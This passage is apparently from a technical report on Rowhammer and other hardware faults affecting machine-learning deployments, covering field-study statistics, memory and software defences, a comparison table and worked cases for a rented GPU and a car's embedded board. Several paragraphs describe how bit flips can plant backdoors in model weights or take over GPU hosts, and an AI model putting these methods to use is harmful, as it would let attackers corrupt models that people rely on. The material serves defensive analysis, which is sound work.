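0.96^83 ≈ 3%.

But the Phoenix attack flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules it was tested on, so the testing tools are a more likely explanation than the memory. Heckel and colleagues also think they may have underestimated DDR5's vulnerability, because nobody had reliable methods for testing it.

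Heckel and colleagues found a similar gap between processors. Bits flipped in 15.8% of the datasets from Intel machines but only 1.3% of those from AMD machines. Most Rowhammer research has used Intel processors, and the team could not add the first tool that works well on AMD to their study in time.

In 524 of the 880 datasets without flips, the test had failed to work out the address mapping, which most of the tools need to run. The share of vulnerable machines was higher where the mapping succeeded. Heckel and colleagues put that share at 27.8%, but they divide all 126 datasets with flips by the 453 with a known mapping. Their breakdown by processor implies that 29 of the 126 had no known mapping, which leaves 97 of 453, or 21%.

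Longer tests also found bit flips more often, in 4.7% of the three-hour tests, 10.6% of the eight-hour tests and 30.7% of the 60-hour tests. Part of this increase may come from the choice of machines, since the researchers used the 60-hour setting for the computer rooms at their own institution.

Other features of the study could make the share too high. The test used large memory pages, which an ordinary program usually cannot get without administrator rights. The participants were volunteers, many recruited at conferences, so their computers are not a random sample. The 12.5% figure is best understood as the share of computers on which automatic tools succeeded under these conditions. The share with vulnerable memory is probably higher.

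### Secret designs

Manufacturers keep their TRR designs secret, which makes such differences hard to interpret. If the A10 has better TRR than the A6000, an outsider cannot confirm it, and a buyer cannot ask for the same design in another card. The manufacturer could also change the design in a later batch without the buyer knowing.

However, publishing a design does not ensure that anyone uses it. JEDEC's DDR5, HBM3 and GDDR6 standards include refresh management (RFM), yet the desktop processors that *McSee* tested never sent the RFM command. SafeGuard and other published designs for memory tags do not appear to have reached products either. Secrecy therefore hinders people from checking a defence more than from copying it. Cost and the need for memory and processor makers to coordinate are probably larger obstacles to adoption.

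### Chips already in use

The Phoenix researchers, quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), say that DRAM devices already in use "cannot be updated" and will stay vulnerable for many years. Owners cannot change the circuits, but they can sometimes change memory settings such as the refresh rate. *Retrospective* (2023), which looks back at the 2014 study that drew attention to Rowhammer, reports that a higher refresh rate was the only practical remedy for machines that customers already had.

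A setting helps only if the platform offers it. Computer makers can change the refresh rate of main memory through firmware, but the NVIDIA advice that OSG passed on in August 2026 does not include faster refresh for graphics cards. Intel could fix its voltage flaw on existing processors because the weakness was in a software control that an update could disable.

Memory is also easier to replace on some platforms than on others. A server owner can swap a DDR module for a better one, but manufacturers solder GDDR6 chips to the graphics card, so its owner would have to replace the whole card.

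### Product tiers and default settings

Two customers with the same model of card can have different protection. The A6000 supports error-correcting code (ECC), but according to Hu and colleagues, GDDR6 cards come with it switched off. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. They withheld the companies' names to protect customers. ECC is probably left off because it reduces speed and usable memory.

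NVIDIA's main recommendation at the time was to enable ECC, but the provider used in GPUThor did not let its customers do so, even though the hardware supported it.

Owners of more expensive GPUs often have less to configure. According to TechSpot, Blackwell and Hopper cards that support ECC inside the memory chips turn it on automatically, while owners of earlier models have to check the setting. NVIDIA's advice on system-level ECC covers workstation and data-centre products, which leaves out the GeForce RTX 3060, a desktop card. GeForge found more than five times as many bit flips on that card as on an A6000.

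Default settings are the easiest of these problems to solve. A cloud company can turn on ECC and the IOMMU without new hardware, and let customers who need the extra speed opt out of ECC.

### One fault and one attacker

A fix could fail against a different fault even if all machines had the same, fully documented chips. Memory tags in Intel SGX detect flipped bits in DRAM, but the Plundervolt attack corrupted calculations before the processor computed the tags. RADAR checks the model's weights, so it would not detect FrameFlip's changes to a math library.

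A defence that stops one attacker can also fail against another, even when the hardware and the type of fault are the same. Renting a whole GPU stops other customers from hammering the weights, but it does not stop a malicious program on a single-user machine from taking over the host, as in GPUBreach.

The effectiveness of a defence can also depend on the number of faults, as it did for ECC on the A6000 before GPUThor. A buyer therefore needs to know which attack the manufacturer tested a defence against, and how strong that attack was.

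### Attacks do not transfer easily either

Attackers face the same differences between machines. In the laboratory, Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules its developers tested. In the field study, it ran to completion in 299 datasets and flipped bits in 40 of them, or 13.4%. Tools for older memory transferred even less well. One flipped bits in 47 DDR3 datasets but only two DDR4 datasets.

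Devices of the same model also differ. *FP-Rowhammer* (2023) reports tests on about 3,600 2-megabyte pieces of memory across 36 identical DDR4 modules. Each piece had its own set of flipping bits, distinctive enough to help identify a computer. Hammering the same piece again did not always flip the same bits.

Roy and colleagues consider this variation a serious obstacle to planting a backdoor in a model. They cite an estimate that 0.05% of memory cells, or one in 2,000, are vulnerable. If vulnerable cells occur at random, only one 4-kilobyte page in 2,000 has one at a particular position. Only one page in 4 million has them at two particular positions, and 4 million pages would fill 16 gigabytes. Two earlier backdoor designs required flipping 12 and 84 specific bits, and neither took into account which bits the memory could flip.

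The ROBBIN attack first measures which bits flip on the target machine and then builds the backdoor from those bits. It worked on all three DDR4 chips tested. The measurements remain useful as long as the service stays on the same machine, so variation between devices mostly delays the attacker. GPUThor made that delay very short on GPUs, at least with ECC off.

Attackers can also choose easier targets, while an operator has to protect every machine. Suppose an attacker can reach 20 unrelated computers like those in the field study. The chance that existing tools work on at least one is

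1 − (1 − 0.113)^20 ≈ 91%.

Differences between machines protect one particular victim much better than they protect a large group, though they do make it harder to write a single program that attacks every computer it reaches.

### Whether standards could help

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) is the most promising way to build a Rowhammer defence that works across platforms. Its security does not depend on a hidden tracker, so another manufacturer could build the same design and prove the same limit on row activations.

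But a manufacturer can follow the standard and still choose an unsafe limit. The memory controller also has to respond to the alerts, and experience with RFM suggests that it might not. PRAC also doesn't help with chips that people already own.

A stronger standard would require both the counters and the controller's response, and include a public test. It could solve much of the Rowhammer problem for new memory, but it would not protect against voltage faults or software that overwrites a model's code.

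### Whether software checks can fill the gap

Checks on the weights are easier to move between platforms than defences built into the memory. RADAR's checksum needs only simple integer arithmetic, which any processor can do. It works the same way on DDR5 and HBM, whether Rowhammer or a laser changed the weight.

A slowdown measured on one workload may not apply to another. RADAR slowed an image classifier only slightly, but a separate check after every token would roughly halve the speed of a large language model. Checks on code are even harder to move between platforms. BitShield works on models compiled for a CPU, and WarpGuard depends on the machine code of NVIDIA GPUs.

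Software flaws can affect many platforms at once. NVIDIA uses the same driver for many cards, so the flaws behind GPUBreach also affect cards whose memory has shown no flips. One corrected driver could therefore block this attack route on all these cards, including those with vulnerable memory.

### The defences compared

Costs in the table come from different machines and programs, so they give only a rough idea of what an owner should expect.

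| Defence | Faults covered | What it protects | Platforms | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRR | Rowhammer | All data in the memory | DDR4, DDR5 and apparently GDDR6 | Little visible cost | Attackers have flipped bits on all three |
| Faster refresh | Rowhammer | All data in the memory | Computers whose firmware allows it | Speed and power | Doubling the rate was not enough |
| RFM | Rowhammer | All data in the memory | Apparently some NVIDIA GPUs; unused by tested DDR5 desktop processors | Pauses; a 4.8-fold slowdown under deliberate attack | Still needs a good tracker; delays leak information |
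| PRAC | Rowhammer | All data in the memory | Optional in DDR5 | About 1% on Intel desktop processors; unknown on GPUs | Alerts leak information and can slow other users |
| SECDED ECC | Flipped bits in memory | All data in the memory | Servers, workstation and data-centre GPUs | Up to 10% of speed and 6% of memory on GDDR6 cards | Two flips in a code word stop the GPU; three can pass unnoticed |
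| Memory tags | Flipped bits in memory | All memory, or only page tables | Intel SGX and TDX; otherwise research designs | About 1% in simulations | Miss wrong calculations; alarms interrupt the service |
| BitShield | Changed code or weights | Compiled image classifiers | CPUs | 2.5% on average | Missed 7.5% of attacks on weights |
| WarpGuard | Wrong return addresses and jumps | Order in which GPU code runs | NVIDIA GPUs | Depends on the program | Misses changed instructions |
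| Weight checksums | Changed weights | Weights | Most processors | Under 2% for small models | Some changes cancel out; code is not covered |
| IOMMU | Forbidden access by a device | Main memory | PCs and servers, often off by default | Some slower transfers | GPUBreach got past it through the driver |
| Separate page tables | Rowhammer | Page tables | Proposed for NVIDIA GPUs | About 0.2% of memory, plus gaps | Fails if the driver has the wrong row layout |
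| One customer per GPU | Rowhammer by other customers | The customer's data | Any rented GPU | Paying for idle capacity | Does not protect the host |
| Locked voltage and clock | Faults caused by software controls | Calculations | Some Intel processors | Less control over power use | Does not stop tampering with the board |
| Matrix check with stored sums | Wrong products and flipped weights | Matrix multiplication | Most processors, with rewritten code | Little extra arithmetic | Misses errors as small as rounding |

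### A rented workstation GPU

Suppose a small company rents an RTX A4000 to run a language model with 7 billion FP16 weights, which take up 14 of the card's 16 gigabytes. Lin and colleagues have flipped bits on this model of card, so the company should assume that the card's memory is vulnerable.

ECC is the first thing to check. Enabling it uses about 1 gigabyte, which halves the memory left after loading the weights. The company might then have to limit the length of conversations or convert the weights to INT8. ECC is much easier to accept on the larger A6000, which has 48 gigabytes, because it would take only about 3 of the 34 gigabytes left over.

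If the provider does not allow ECC, the company cannot fully compensate. It can check the weights once a minute with little overhead and reload them after an error, but this would not detect a corrupted page table. Moving to another provider is safer. The absence of reported flips on the A10 is limited evidence that it is a good alternative, because the published GPUThor test covered only one gigabyte. NVIDIA recommends data-centre products for customers who need more assurance, and those with error containment also limit the disruption from a detected error.

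The company should rent the whole card if it can, because this removes the threat from other customers during the rental. Earlier customers are a smaller concern, because one who recorded which cells are weak would need to run a program on the card again to use that knowledge. The company can also use NVIDIA's management tool to check whether row remapping has failed. A failure is a good reason to ask for another card.

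The provider is responsible for the IOMMU and the host's driver, and should give each customer a separate virtual machine, not just a container.

### An embedded board in a vehicle

A car might use a Jetson AGX Orin to recognise road signs. The board's CPU and GPU share one set of LPDDR5 chips, so graphics memory cannot be physically separated from main memory. A GPU program that flips bits could therefore directly corrupt the operating system's data.

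There is little evidence about Rowhammer on LPDDR memory. Hu and colleagues cite a threshold of 4,800 activations for LPDDR4, about half the 10,000 they give for DDR4. The field study found no flips in 20 LPDDR5 datasets, but its tools were made mainly for Intel computers. Measurements of memory delays suggest that the AGX Orin uses refresh management (RFM), a defence against Rowhammer. NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC also covers Jetson products, so the car maker should enable it where the board supports it.

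A car's computer does not run other customers' programs. If the board accepts only signed software, an attacker has to find a bug before attempting Rowhammer. Physical access is a greater concern than in a data centre, because an attacker could practise with low voltage or electromagnetic pulses on an identical board and then try the method on a parked car. Voltage sensors and checks on the calculations are more useful in a car than another defence in the DRAM.

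Checks also have to be fast. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 28 metres in a second, so checking the weights once a second could be too late. Fortunately, an image classifier is small. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, or 25 megabytes in INT8. At 200 gigabytes per second, the board can read them in

0.025 ÷ 200 = 0.000125 seconds, or about 0.13 milliseconds.

At 30 images a second, a check after every image would take about 0.4% of the time, not counting the arithmetic. A matrix check with stored sums could also cover errors in the multiplication.

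A cloud service can stop and reload after an alarm, but a moving car needs another way to keep driving safely. A second computer with its own power supply could take over, or the car could slow down and return control to the driver.

Cars often stay on the road for more than ten years, and the maker cannot easily replace memory soldered to the board, but it can update the software checks when researchers publish a new attack. The maker should also repeat its fault tests if it changes memory supplier during production, because two boards with the same name and processor could then have different defences against Rowhammer.
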